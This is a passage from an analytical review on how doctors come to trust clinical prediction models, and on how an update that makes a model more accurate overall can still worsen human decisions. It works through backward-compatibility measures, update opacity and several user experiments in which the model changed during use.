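A log of doctors' responses is closer to behaviour than an interview is. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied a model that flags hospital patients at high risk of dying, to prompt doctors to discuss what care the patient wants. Hospitalists, the doctors who look after patients on the wards, could record whether they agreed with each alert.

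Between December 2020 and December 2024, hospitalists responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. They disagreed more often when patients were younger, less severely ill or had certain diagnoses, including Covid-19. The links with age and severity suggest that hospitalists, like the clinicians using CONCERN, were comparing the alert with how ill the patient seemed. The rate covers only alerts that received a response, so it doesn't show how often doctors ignored them.

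Saleska and colleagues then tested whether the hospitalists' judgement improved the predictions. The model sent alerts for patients with a risk of at least 25%, and the researchers compared two ways of shortening the list of alerts. One kept only the patients whose alerts the hospitalist agreed with, and the other raised the threshold to 50%. Both had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for death within 30 days, only slightly better than guessing. Relying on agreement kept more of the patients who died, but also more of those who survived, because the hospitalists agreed with 84% of alerts and so removed few patients.

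When hospitalists agreed with an alert, patients were much more likely to have a documented discussion about their care, a referral to palliative care or a change in their resuscitation instructions. Saleska and colleagues conclude that agreement was critical for prompting these actions. The log data aren't enough to establish that, because some doctors may have planned the discussion before they saw the alert. The researchers used statistical weighting to make the two groups of patients more comparable, but weighting can't account for unrecorded plans.

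### Why stated trust is weak evidence of reliance

Clinicians can approve of a score without using it. Khan and colleagues interviewed 22 people, of whom 18 already knew of VOCAL-Penn but only nine used it regularly. Easy access at the right moment may matter more than a good reason to trust the score, and many interviewees asked for quick calculators inside the patient's record.

People may also say they trust a tool they have never used. For *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm* (2026), Lam, Barras and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, pharmacists and computing specialists at three Australian hospitals about a score for the risk of harm from medicines. The participants heard a description of the score but didn't see it working. Many were open to using such a tool, which the researchers attribute to a general confidence in technology built up through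 earlier changes, such as the move from paper charts to electronic records. In an earlier study of the same score, pharmacists used it too little for it to have much effect.

Staff can also see benefits in a tool whose advice they doubt, and a question about trust alone would miss them. Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues (2020), in *A lesson in implementation*, collected 45 responses from clinic staff before the diabetes tool arrived and 38 afterwards. Only 14% of users would have recommended it, and they often found its suggestions poor. Even so, favourable answers about the coordination of care rose from 11 to 21, and unfavourable ones fell from 14 to 3. Staff most liked that the tool got the team talking about patients' needs.

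Participants in the CONCERN study knew that their interviewer belonged to the team behind the tool, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have held back criticism as a result. The researchers' framework defines trust as both confidence in a system's advice and willingness to act on it, but a nurse who is willing to act on a red warning may still not do so on a busy night. At Duke, some residents who were supposed to use the score said they weren't the main decision-makers at discharge, so even complete trust in it might have changed little.

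### Questions about a change of model

None of these studies reports asking clinicians how they would respond, or had responded, to a new version of a score they were using.

| Study | What it contains on changes of model |
| --- | --- |
| Sperber and colleagues | No reported question, though the Duke score's full name is "Unplanned readmission model version 1" |
| Romero-Brufau and colleagues, La Crosse survey | None of the six statements concerns a change |
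| Romero-Brufau and colleagues, diabetes survey | The abstract mentions no such question; the surveys compare having no tool with having one |
| Schwartz and colleagues | No reported question; a call to study "differing versions" refers to different kinds of system |
| *Barriers and Enablers for Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Tool* | The tool was still at the planning stage, so staff had no earlier version to compare |
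| Thai | The abstract mentions no such question |
| Khan and colleagues | A comparison with a rival score, but no reported question about a new version of VOCAL-Penn |
| Lam and colleagues | Participants wanted regular audits, a way to override scores and continuing improvements; no reported question about how they would cope with a changed score |
| Saleska and colleagues | A log rather than interviews; the abstract doesn't say whether the model changed during the four years |

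Singapore would be a good place to ask clinicians how a model update affects their trust. Healthcare IT News reports that CARES-ML grew out of a calculator that a hospital there developed in 2018, so some of the hospital's staff may have used both. An interviewer could show them a patient whom the two tools rate differently and ask which rating they would follow.

Even without interviews, researchers could use the hospitalists' log to compare how often doctors disagreed with alerts for similar patients before and after the model or its threshold changed, if the date of the change is known. A jump in disagreement would suggest that doctors had noticed the change. If the rate stayed the same while the alerts became less accurate, doctors would probably be following the new version out of habit.

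## Why a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

The idea that a more accurate model could mislead a doctor comes from a thought experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). A doctor uses a model to decide which patients to enrol in a support programme after discharge. The programme is costly but should make readmission less likely. The model is 95% accurate at predicting who will be readmitted, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors, so she might make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

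The doctor and both models are hypothetical. Bansal and colleagues write that real work on reducing readmissions motivated the example, but its figures don't come from patients' records. The example explains how an update could do harm, but it isn't evidence that one has.

### The doctor's mental model

A mental model is a user's learned beliefs about when a model is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues assume that users build one by repeating four steps: a patient is ready for discharge, the model recommends an action, the doctor decides, and she gets a reward that depends on whether her decision was right and what resources it took.

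In its simplest form, a mental model is a function, m, that is true or false for each patient x. The doctor in the example trusts the model only for elderly patients, so m(x) is true for them and false for everyone else. Bansal and colleagues accept that real mental models are less perfect, because people see a limited number of cases and can't remember or analyse all of them.

A doctor who understands when the model tends to be wrong can make more accurate decisions with it than either would alone. If the model makes errors only on younger patients, and the doctor is good at judging those patients, she should follow it for the elderly and ignore it for the rest. If an update moves the errors to elderly patients, the same rule will lead her to follow the model's mistakes.

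### Compatible updates

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that depend on the software still work. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people who depend on a model. In their notation, h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, and A(x, u) is true if u is the right action for patient x. A prediction that the patient will return counts as a recommendation to enrol her in the programme.

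An update is *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if the new model is right for every patient for whom the user trusted the old model and the old model was right:

for all x, [m(x) and A(x, h₁(x))] ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

An update is *globally compatible* if the new model is right for every patient the old model got right, whether or not anyone trusted it:

for all x, A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x))

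A globally compatible update is locally compatible with every possible mental model, so a developer could aim for one without finding out what hundreds of doctors believe. In practice, few updates will meet such a strict standard. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a compatibility score, which is the number of patients both models got right divided by the number the old model got right. With true counted as 1 and false as 0, the formula is:

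C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

An update can get a perfect score without helping the doctor. Suppose an update removed half of the old model's errors on younger patients and added no new ones. Its score would be 1, but the doctor would make the same decisions as before, because she ignores the model for younger patients.

### The example worked on 1,000 discharges

Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are elderly. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new one makes 20, all on elderly patients. The doctor follows the model only for the elderly and uses her own judgement for the 800 younger patients, 40 of whom she gets wrong.

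| | With the old model | With the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's errors on elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Model's errors on younger patients | 50 | 0 |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Doctor's errors on elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Doctor's errors on younger patients | 40 | 40 |
| Accuracy of the doctor's decisions | 96% | 94% |

The doctor's errors on elderly patients rise from 0 to 20, while her errors on younger patients stay at 40 because she doesn't use the model for them. Her rule made sense before the update, since following the old model for younger patients would have led to 50 errors instead of 40. A less careful colleague who followed the model for every patient would have gone from 50 errors to 20. In this example, the update harms only the doctor who had learned when to rely on the old model.

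The harm done by the 20 errors depends on whether they are missed readmissions or false alarms, which an accuracy score counts equally. If 40 of the 200 elderly patients are going to be readmitted and the new model misses 20 of them, half of those who needed the programme will go home without it. If the model instead flags 20 patients who would have stayed well, the hospital pays for 20 places that nobody needed.

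### What the compatibility score can hide

The old model was right for all 200 elderly patients and 750 younger ones, or 950 in total. The new model is also right for 180 of those elderly patients and all 750 of those younger ones, or 930 in total. The compatibility score is therefore 930/950, or 0.979, overall, but only 180/200, or 0.9, among elderly patients, the only ones for whom the doctor uses the model.

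The overall score would be 0.979 no matter which patients the 20 new errors affected. If they all affected younger patients whom the old model had got right, the doctor's decisions wouldn't change. If they were spread evenly across ages, she would make about four more errors. A high overall score also doesn't rule out all 20 errors falling on patients she leaves to the model.

The lowest possible score for a 98% accurate replacement in this example is 0.979, because such a model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A hospital that accepted every update scoring above 0.95 would therefore accept any such model. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) uses a related measure, the negative flip rate, which is the number of new errors as a share of all cases. This rate can't exceed the new model's error rate, and in this example both are 2%.

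All 20 errors in this calculation are new, yet the score is close to 1, which contradicts a remark by Bansal and colleagues that the score will be 0 if all the errors are new. The score would be 0 only if the new model were wrong for all 950 patients the old one got right, which would make it at most 5% accurate.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a very accurate model can have a high compatibility score even if most of its errors are new. The paper adds a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. This share is 0 when every error is new, as in this example. But it would also be 0 if all 20 new errors were on younger patients and did the doctor no harm. To find out whether an update puts the doctor's patients at risk, a developer has to count new errors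 separately among the patients for whom she relies on the model.

All these measures depend on knowing the correct answer for each patient. Hatherley gives sepsis as a case where this is difficult, because doctors have no universally agreed definition or test for it. Readmissions are easier to count, but when extra help prevents a flagged patient from being readmitted, a correct flag can look like an error.

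### Real readmission models are much less accurate

Readmission models fall far short of 95% accuracy, and even a useless model can look accurate because most patients aren't readmitted. *Aligning Patient Discharge Curricula to Patient-Reported Outcomes in Sub Internship* cites 14 readmissions for every 100 adult admissions in the United States in 2020. A model that always predicted no readmission would therefore be right about 86% of the time.

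*Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (Sharma, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared LACE with five other models on 5,371 general-medicine admissions at an Australian hospital, of which 19.1% led to a readmission. LACE had an AUC of 0.61, and the others ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. An AUC of 0.61 is too low for any threshold to reach 95% accuracy on these patients. The published figures imply that a cut-off of 10 LACE points would correctly classify about 60% of them, while predicting that nobody would be readmitted would be right for 81%.

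Models for narrower groups of patients often do better. *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions* combines four studies of readmission in chronic lung disease and gives an overall AUC of 0.73. For patients who have had a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries, *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Readmission After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* gives an AUC of 0.80, although the reviewers judged every study they included to be at high risk of bias.

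A developer's first results can also be much too optimistic. In *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients*, a neural network for people with diabetes and heart failure was 86% accurate on the patients used to train it but only 63% accurate on the validation group.

Low accuracy makes it much harder for a doctor to learn a rule like "trust it for the elderly". In the worked example, the old model is wrong for none of the elderly patients and about 6% of the younger ones. By a standard sample-size calculation, a researcher would need about 120 patients in each group, with known outcomes, to detect that difference reliably. With error rates of 25% and 31%, the gap is about the same, but the researcher would need more than 800 in each group. A doctor relying on memory would probably need at least as many.

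Yet a less accurate model can also make more new errors after an update. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models that were about 70% accurate, using the same data for both models and varying only the random choices made during training. The second model misclassified an average of 5.5% of the cases that the first got right, and the paper's other measure implies a figure nearer 9%. A real readmission update could therefore produce more new errors than the hypothetical one, but those errors may be scattered among patients for whom no doctor had a clear rule.

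### Outcomes that arrive late or never

In the setting Bansal and colleagues describe, the user gets feedback after every decision. In their experiment, a game played by online workers, the feedback was immediate. Doctors using a readmission score seldom get feedback like this. *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians* describes hospitalists as particularly short of feedback because they don't see their patients after discharge.

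Patients may also be readmitted to a different hospital. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research that puts the share at 15–20%. *Data-driven insights into interhospital care fragmentation* reports 36% among 963,320 readmissions of patients aged 65 and over, although its yearly shares, which rise from 36% to 46%, don't fit well with that overall figure. Feedback to doctors based only on a hospital's own records would miss all these patients. The 13.0% readmission rate in *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* also leaves them out, because it includes only returns to the same hospital.

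Missing feedback would also slow the doctor's recovery from a bad update. In the worked example, the new model is wrong for one elderly patient in ten. If the doctor learned every outcome immediately, she would see the first error after about ten elderly patients on average. If she learned only one outcome in five, she would see it after about 50, plus the wait for the outcome, and the model would have been wrong for about five of them.

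The clinicians using CONCERN judged it mostly by whether it agreed with them, and experiments suggest this is common when people don't learn the outcomes. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who received no feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often. The advisers' accuracy didn't affect reported trust, though it did affect how much the advice changed participants' confidence. Participants in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) rated decision aids as less predictable when they got no feedback after each question. They also thought aids with human-like errors were more accurate than aids with the opposite error pattern.

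A doctor may therefore learn that a score usually matches her own judgment of elderly patients without learning whether it is accurate. To notice the match, she has to form her own opinion of each patient, which gives her a chance to spot a change after an update. The hypothetical doctor has no such chance because she relies on the model's predictions for elderly patients. Doctors in readmission work seem unlikely to develop the hypothetical doctor's kind of mental model, with a sharp boundary learned from the model's errors.

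A written rule could have the same effect without anyone learning from experience. Suppose a validation study finds that the old model works best for elderly patients, so the hospital enrols patients over 75 according to the score and lets the ward team decide for everyone else. After the update, this policy would produce the same 20 errors as the doctor.

Srivastava and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example from a finance department, where staff keep a list of fake company names found on fraudulent receipts, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. After an update, the text-recognition software is more accurate overall but reads the zeros as letters, so the name no longer matches the list and the fraud goes undetected. In hospitals, too, outdated rules may be a more realistic danger than outdated mental models.

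### A doctor who checks every case

Many doctors would judge each patient themselves and use the score as a second opinion. Suppose such a doctor is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 patients before seeing the score, her errors are independent of the model's, and she changes her mind in a quarter of the cases where her judgment differs from the model's prediction. With the old model, she would correct about 12 of her errors but make about 12 new ones, so she would still be wrong about 50 patients. With the new model, she would also correct about 12 but make only about five new errors, leaving about 43.

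The update helps this doctor because she gives the model the same weight for every patient. In the example from Bansal and colleagues, the update does harm because the doctor relies heavily on the model for one group of patients and not at all for another, and the new errors fall in the first group. Whether a more accurate model leads to worse decisions therefore depends on how unevenly doctors rely on it, which the hospital studies didn't measure.

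Checking every case gives only partial protection. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people labelled difficult images that a model had passed to them. On the images the model got wrong, their accuracy was generally no better than chance, and it fell below chance when they could see the model's prediction. People also moved further towards the model's answer when they were less confident in their own.

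The same images tended to be hard for both people and the model. At Parkland, too, the readmission model did worse on the patients doctors felt unsure about. If the same patients are hard for both doctors and models, a doctor who checks every case will catch fewer new errors than the calculation above assumes, and the model will correct fewer of her errors.

### Update opacity

Even a doctor who notices that the model's output has changed may be unable to tell why. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity and treats it as a type of inference opacity, the inability to tell why a model gives a particular output.

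Update opacity concerns how a model's outputs change over time, so explaining the current output doesn't remove it. For example, a doctor may see on her screen that two recent emergency visits and a low sodium level contributed most to a patient's 17% predicted risk. That doesn't explain why a patient with the same record had a predicted risk of 26% last week.

Doctors already have to decide how far to change their own judgement when it differs from the output of a model they can't question. Hatherley argues that after an update, they may also have to choose between the model's old and new outputs. Some may accept the new output because they are mentally exhausted or assume the latest version must be better. He expects the problem to be worst for users who knew the old version well and were confident in it.

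Hatherley also argues that users will take longer to adjust if they can't tell how the model's reasoning has changed. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tests it. His evidence that updates cause large drops in performance comes from Bansal and colleagues, who tested people playing a game rather than clinicians.

One remedy he considers is to use models simple enough for users to follow. Suppose a revised LACE gave two points for an emergency admission instead of three. A doctor could see immediately why the 74-year-old woman with pneumonia had dropped from 11 points to 10, though not whether the new version was better for patients like her. In the Australian study, Sharma and colleagues found that ordinary regression did as well as the machine-learning models or better. If those results are typical, the objection that simple models may be less accurate is weak for general-medicine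 readmissions.

### The double-standard objection

People change their minds without explanation too. A doctor may ask a kidney specialist about two similar patients a year apart and get opposite advice. Expert committees regularly revise guidelines for diabetes and cancer, and many doctors who follow them may not know why. Hatherley considers the objection that it is a double standard to worry about unexplained changes in a model but accept them from experts and guidelines.

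He replies first that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and many doctors became confused and distrustful. He then gives several reasons to worry more about models:

- A doctor can ask a colleague why his advice has changed, but she can't question a model in the same way.
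- A small change in the training data can greatly alter a model's output, while he thinks human experts' judgement is more stable.
- People tend to use automated advice as a substitute for looking for information themselves, so they may not notice when it gets worse.
- A single model can affect far more decisions than a single expert.

These arguments work better against the comparison with colleagues than against the one with guidelines. A doctor can't question a printed guideline either, and a national guideline may influence more decisions than one hospital's readmission score. Developers can also explain what changed in a model, just as a committee can publish its reasons for a revision. The remaining difference is that a committee usually changes a few recommendations, which a doctor can read, while retraining can change every patient's predicted risk by a different amount.

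The second argument also depends on the type of model. Anyone can work out the effect of changing one item in a point score, so a revised LACE would be more like a revised guideline than a retrained neural network.

### A problem of access to information

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, shift the emphasis from how a model works to what its users can find out. They describe update opacity as a failure of "epistemic accessibility", meaning that users don't get information about an important change in a form they can understand and act on. On this view, a doctor needs to know enough about the change to judge what the model's output now means, but doesn't need a full account of how the new model works.

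Even when the model stays the same, a new threshold, a change in how the software processes data or a redesigned screen can alter what an output means to the person reading it.

Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which the information can fail to reach users, and each could happen with a readmission score. First, nobody may have it in a usable form, for instance because the hospital didn't keep the old model's predictions and can't compare them with the new ones. Second, the information may exist but the doctor can't get to it in time, perhaps because the error rates by age are on page 40 of a technical file. Third, she may receive it but be unable to use it. If the hospital emails her that the AUC has risen from 0.68 to 0.71 after retraining, that is accurate but doesn't help her decide about the patient in front of her.

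Their main example, also invented, is a system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After eight months of use, the hospital network's CT scanners get new software, and the developer retrains the model to account for it. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases change. Experienced staff notice a different pattern of overnight alerts almost immediately.

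Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it keeps a patient under observation when the patient should have gone to a specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The developer can show that the system met its requirements, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the system, but neither can show that this doctor knew what had changed.

In both the stroke and readmission examples, a model improves overall but behaves differently for elderly patients. The stroke example is more realistic in that the staff have a general sense of how the system behaves rather than a rule that is always right for one group. Emergency staff may also learn much sooner whether a decision was right, so they have a better chance of developing that sense than doctors who use a readmission score.

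The hypothetical readmission doctor might need only one sentence: "The new version makes more errors on elderly patients." She could then start judging those patients herself without knowing anything about the model's weights. Ferrario and Hatherley propose showing such notices on the screen where the doctor works. But no one can write that sentence unless the developer has compared the two versions' errors by age, and an accuracy of 98% and a compatibility score of 0.979 would give the developer little reason to do so.

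## Experiments in which the model changed during use

To test whether a model update harms people's decisions, researchers can change the model while people are using it. Participants in these experiments have sorted boxes, judged mushrooms and loans, matched Civil War portraits and trained a computer agent to avoid lava. Researchers do not appear to have run such an experiment with clinicians.

### The 2019 box-sorting game

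Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who came up with the example of the readmission doctor, also ran the best-known experiment on updates. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* reports it in full, and their workshop paper gives a shorter account. The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a web game. Each player saw 150 objects, one at a time, and had to decide whether each was defective.

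An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. Players earned $0.04 for accepting correct advice and lost $0.16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also choose "compute", which stood for doing the task themselves. This always gave the right answer but paid nothing.

The game set the true answers at random, so players could not learn to recognize a defective object, only when to trust Marvin. Marvin's errors followed a rule based on features players could see, such as being wrong about every blue square. The score changed after each decision. In the full study, players learned a rule more easily if it involved fewer features and had no exceptions.

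Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds and 85% of the time after that. The update took one of three forms:

- **Same errors:** Marvin's errors followed the same rule as before, but he was more accurate.
- **Compatible:** He made errors on only some of the objects he used to get wrong, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares.
- **Incompatible:** He began to make errors on objects he used to get right.

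Players' scores fell after the incompatible update, even though the AI, Marvin, was now more accurate. Their scores levelled off as they learned the new rule. Bansal and colleagues conclude that these players did worse than they would have with the old Marvin. Compatible updates improved scores.

The comparison with the old Marvin is weaker than it looks on the graph. The "no update" line was extrapolated from another experiment, not measured in a fourth group that played all 150 rounds, so it can't show whether players would have become tired or continued to improve. The workshop paper doesn't mention the extrapolation. The comparison between compatible and incompatible updates is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that line. The workshop paper's account of the game gives no group sizes or significance tests for either comparison.

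### What the update was worth to a player

The payoffs make it possible to calculate how much a player could gain from the update. Before the update, a player who accepted all of Marvin's advice earned $0.04 in 80% of rounds and lost $0.16 in the other 20%, for an average of zero. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would accept only the correct advice and earn an average of $0.032 a round (80% of $0.04).

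| What the player does | Average per round before | Average per round after | Change over 75 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | $0 | $0.010 | +$0.75 |
| Computes everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Knows exactly when Marvin errs, before and after | $0.032 | $0.034 | +$0.15 |
| Keeps a perfect old rule after a compatible update | $0.032 | $0.032 | $0 |
| Keeps a perfect old rule after an update that moves every error | $0.032 | $0.002 | −$2.25 |

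The last row is a worst case. Suppose Marvin used to be wrong about blue squares, which made up a fifth of the objects. After the update he gets every blue square right but is wrong about other objects, which make up 15% of the total. A player who keeps her old rule still computes the blue squares herself, for no pay, and accepts all the new errors. She would earn more by accepting all of Marvin's answers.

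For a player who always knows when Marvin is wrong, the update is worth $0.002 a round, or $0.15 over the remaining 75 rounds. If nobody tells her that Marvin is now wrong in different cases, she will probably find out by accepting wrong advice. Each time she does, she loses $0.16, which is more than the whole gain. She would need 80 rounds to earn back one such loss and 320 to earn back four.

The payoffs therefore make it almost impossible for an expert player to benefit from an incompatible update in the time available. If the penalty for accepting wrong advice had been smaller, say $0.04, the player could have accepted it three times and still come out slightly ahead.

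However, the payoffs don't guarantee that scores will fall. A player who had learned nothing and accepted everything would have gained $0.75 from any of the three updates. The fall after the incompatible update suggests that many players had learned a useful rule in the first 75 rounds and kept using it after it stopped working. This behavior supports the mechanism in the story of the readmission doctor.

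The update probably looks worse in the game than it would in a hospital. Players couldn't judge an object themselves, so they couldn't spot a wrong recommendation before accepting it. A doctor knows the patient and may notice that a low score looks odd. The game also gave players a perfect alternative to Marvin's advice, which limited how much a better model could help. Doctors' own predictions at Parkland were no more accurate than the model's, so a doctor who learned to use a better model might gain much more than a player could.

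The immediate feedback has the opposite effect, because players could correct an outdated rule much sooner than a doctor could on a ward.

### When the reasons change but the predictions do not

An update can also change the explanations shown with a model's predictions. To test the effect, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, asked Mechanical Turk workers in the United States to judge 30 cases each, 15 before an update and 15 after. For each case, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. Halfway through, the researchers announced the update and made participants wait for it to finish.

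All participants saw the same predictions, but they were randomly assigned to three groups that saw different reasons after the update. In the first group, the updated model cited the same two features as the old model would have. In the second, it usually kept one of those features, and in the third, it usually kept neither.

Wang and Yin ran the experiment once with mushrooms, which participants classified as poisonous or edible, and twice with loans, where participants predicted whether a borrower would default. They chose loans because most people have some idea of what makes a borrower risky. In one loan experiment, the old model's predictions came with reasons that seemed irrelevant, such as the month when the borrower first opened a credit account, and the update could replace these with sensible ones, such as income. In the other, the update could replace sensible reasons with ones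 that seemed irrelevant.

The table compares the group whose reasons changed most with the group whose reasons stayed the same. Effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task | Participants analysed | Change in reasons | Effect on stated trust | Effect on satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | 361 | One set of unfamiliar features to another | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
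| Loans | 394 | Irrelevant to sensible | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) |
| Loans | 412 | Sensible to irrelevant | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |

The evidence is stronger for satisfaction than for stated trust, because both intervals for stated trust just include zero. The effects were larger among participants who could answer three questions about how the old model worked. Their stated trust rose by 0.52 standard deviations when the reasons became sensible and fell by 0.52 when the reasons became irrelevant.

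Changing the reasons had no reliable effect on how often people adopted the model's advice in any of the three experiments. Wang and Yin measured adoption as the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matched the model's prediction. That share includes cases where the participant already agreed with the model, so it could miss a small change in reliance. Counting how often participants switched to the model's answer would be more sensitive.

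Judging by their answers to the three questions, few participants had formed an accurate mental model. Wang and Yin had chosen the first 15 cases so that the same three patterns kept recurring. In one, the model classified mushrooms with smooth caps and closely spaced gills as poisonous. Even so, only 98 of the 361 participants in the mushroom experiment (27%) answered all three questions correctly, as did 112 of 394 (28%) and 120 of 412 (29%) in the loan experiments. Doctors using a readmission score see far messier patterns, though they also have much longer to learn them.

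Among the participants who understood the old model, those who noticed a bigger change in the reasons given for predictions tended to think the new model was more accurate. They had no feedback to base this on, and all groups received equally accurate predictions. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect a new version of anything to be an improvement.

If these results carry over to readmission scores, doctors might complain about an update that lists a patient's postcode instead of recent emergency visits, but still refer much the same patients as before. Wang and Yin deliberately made the changes obvious and think the effects they found are probably upper limits. But the predictions were the same in every group, so their experiments can't show whether people would follow a new model when it makes errors that the old one didn't.

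### Changes that nobody announced

In the portrait experiment, participants had to notice the change for themselves. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people recruited online to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. For each of eight photographs, a face-recognition model produced a ranked list of similar portraits, and the participant looked for the same person among them. Each time, the software randomly used either a Microsoft model released in 2017 or one released in 2021.

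The old model returned an average of 378 portraits per search, and the new one returned 20. After each search from the second onwards, participants said whether they thought the model had changed. To remind them, the screen showed how many portraits each of the last two searches had returned.

When asked whether the model had changed, participants were right 48.87% of the time, about what they would get by guessing at random. Mohanty and colleagues report that participants were better at detecting a change (57%) than at recognizing that the model had stayed the same (38%). But the 57% reflects a readiness to answer "changed" rather than an ability to detect changes, because participants also said the model had changed in 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

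Even so, participants rated the new model more accurate, at an average of 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old one. They could sense that some results were better but could not tell that a different model had produced them.

Participants using the new model also spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer portraits, and had 46% higher odds of declaring a given portrait a match. Believing that the model had changed had no detectable effect on the time spent or the number of portraits examined closely, and participants who believed it scrolled through only about two more results. Mohanty and colleagues compare performance between the two models, but not between people who did and didn't believe that the model had changed, so the effect of that belief on performance is unknown.

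With the new model, participants found 62.6% of the correct matches in their search results, up from 56.1% with the old one. About 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out correct matches that the model never retrieved. In a separate test, the old model retrieved 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying these shares by the participants' success rates suggests that people found roughly 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. This estimate is crude because the averages come from different sets of searches, but the new model probably helped more than the published comparison suggests.

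Participants did only eight searches, and the model could change at any point, so they had little chance to get used to either version. A doctor who had used one readmission score for a year might be more likely to notice a change. However, she would have fewer clues, because a retrained score would still produce one number per patient, and nobody would ask her after each discharge whether the model had changed.

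Mohanty and colleagues also studied ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. The site had added the 2021 model alongside the old one, and users could switch between them. The participants knew that one model was new but received no details about how it differed. Over two weeks, each kept a diary on ten photographs. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and using both for 19.

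Users often gave conflicting explanations of how the new model differed from the old one. One thought the new model concentrated on facial hair, another thought it looked at the eyes and nose, and a third believed it could read text on the photographs. Some found the old model slower, though the two took the same time. These users had experience with the old model and were told about the new one, but they still lacked a shared or accurate idea of what had changed. The same might happen in a hospital that tells staff only that its readmission score is "new and improved".

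### Showing people what an update does

People may be better at judging an update if they can compare the old and new versions in action. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, using a computer agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while trying to avoid lava. Blue and green balls earned points, while red balls, lava and every step lost them. The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280.

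In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The software then searched a bank of ready-made policies, or sets of rules for how the agent moves, and picked the new policy that agreed best with the participant's corrections so far. In the group that received updates automatically, the new policy improved performance in 74% of comparisons on the grid where the participant had made the corrections, but in only 65% when averaged over 18 grids.

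One group received only a written notice of each update. The other three groups watched the old and new policies play side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the grid its members had just corrected, another on a random grid, and the third on a grid chosen to maximize the difference between the two policies' scores.

When an update made the agent worse on average, participants who saw the grid with the largest difference correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the grid they had just corrected rejected it only 42.0% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute the lower rate to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps. But an update could improve play on the familiar grid and make it worse elsewhere, so these participants may instead have judged correctly from an unrepresentative example.

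The groups that watched demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, even though some groups made much better choices than others. A hospital therefore couldn't use doctors' satisfaction with its explanation of an update to judge whether the explanation worked.

A hospital could use a similar approach by showing doctors the recent patients whose risk changed most between the old and new versions of a score. These cases would show only that the versions disagree, not which one is right. The researchers could choose a demonstration that showed which policy was better because they knew how many points each policy scored on every grid.

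Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, *Trust development and repair in AI-assisted decision-making during complementary expertise*, as finding that even a simple notice of an update can help restore trust after a model has made errors. If the update hasn't fixed the problem, the notice may encourage people to follow the same errors again.

### How slowly people revise their beliefs

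An outdated mental model does less harm if people correct it quickly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI assistance for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

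The rating didn't change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, and it moved by less than five points in 76.4%. Participants were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

Biswas and colleagues compared these ratings with those of an ideal learner, who treats her starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases. Her new belief is:

p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

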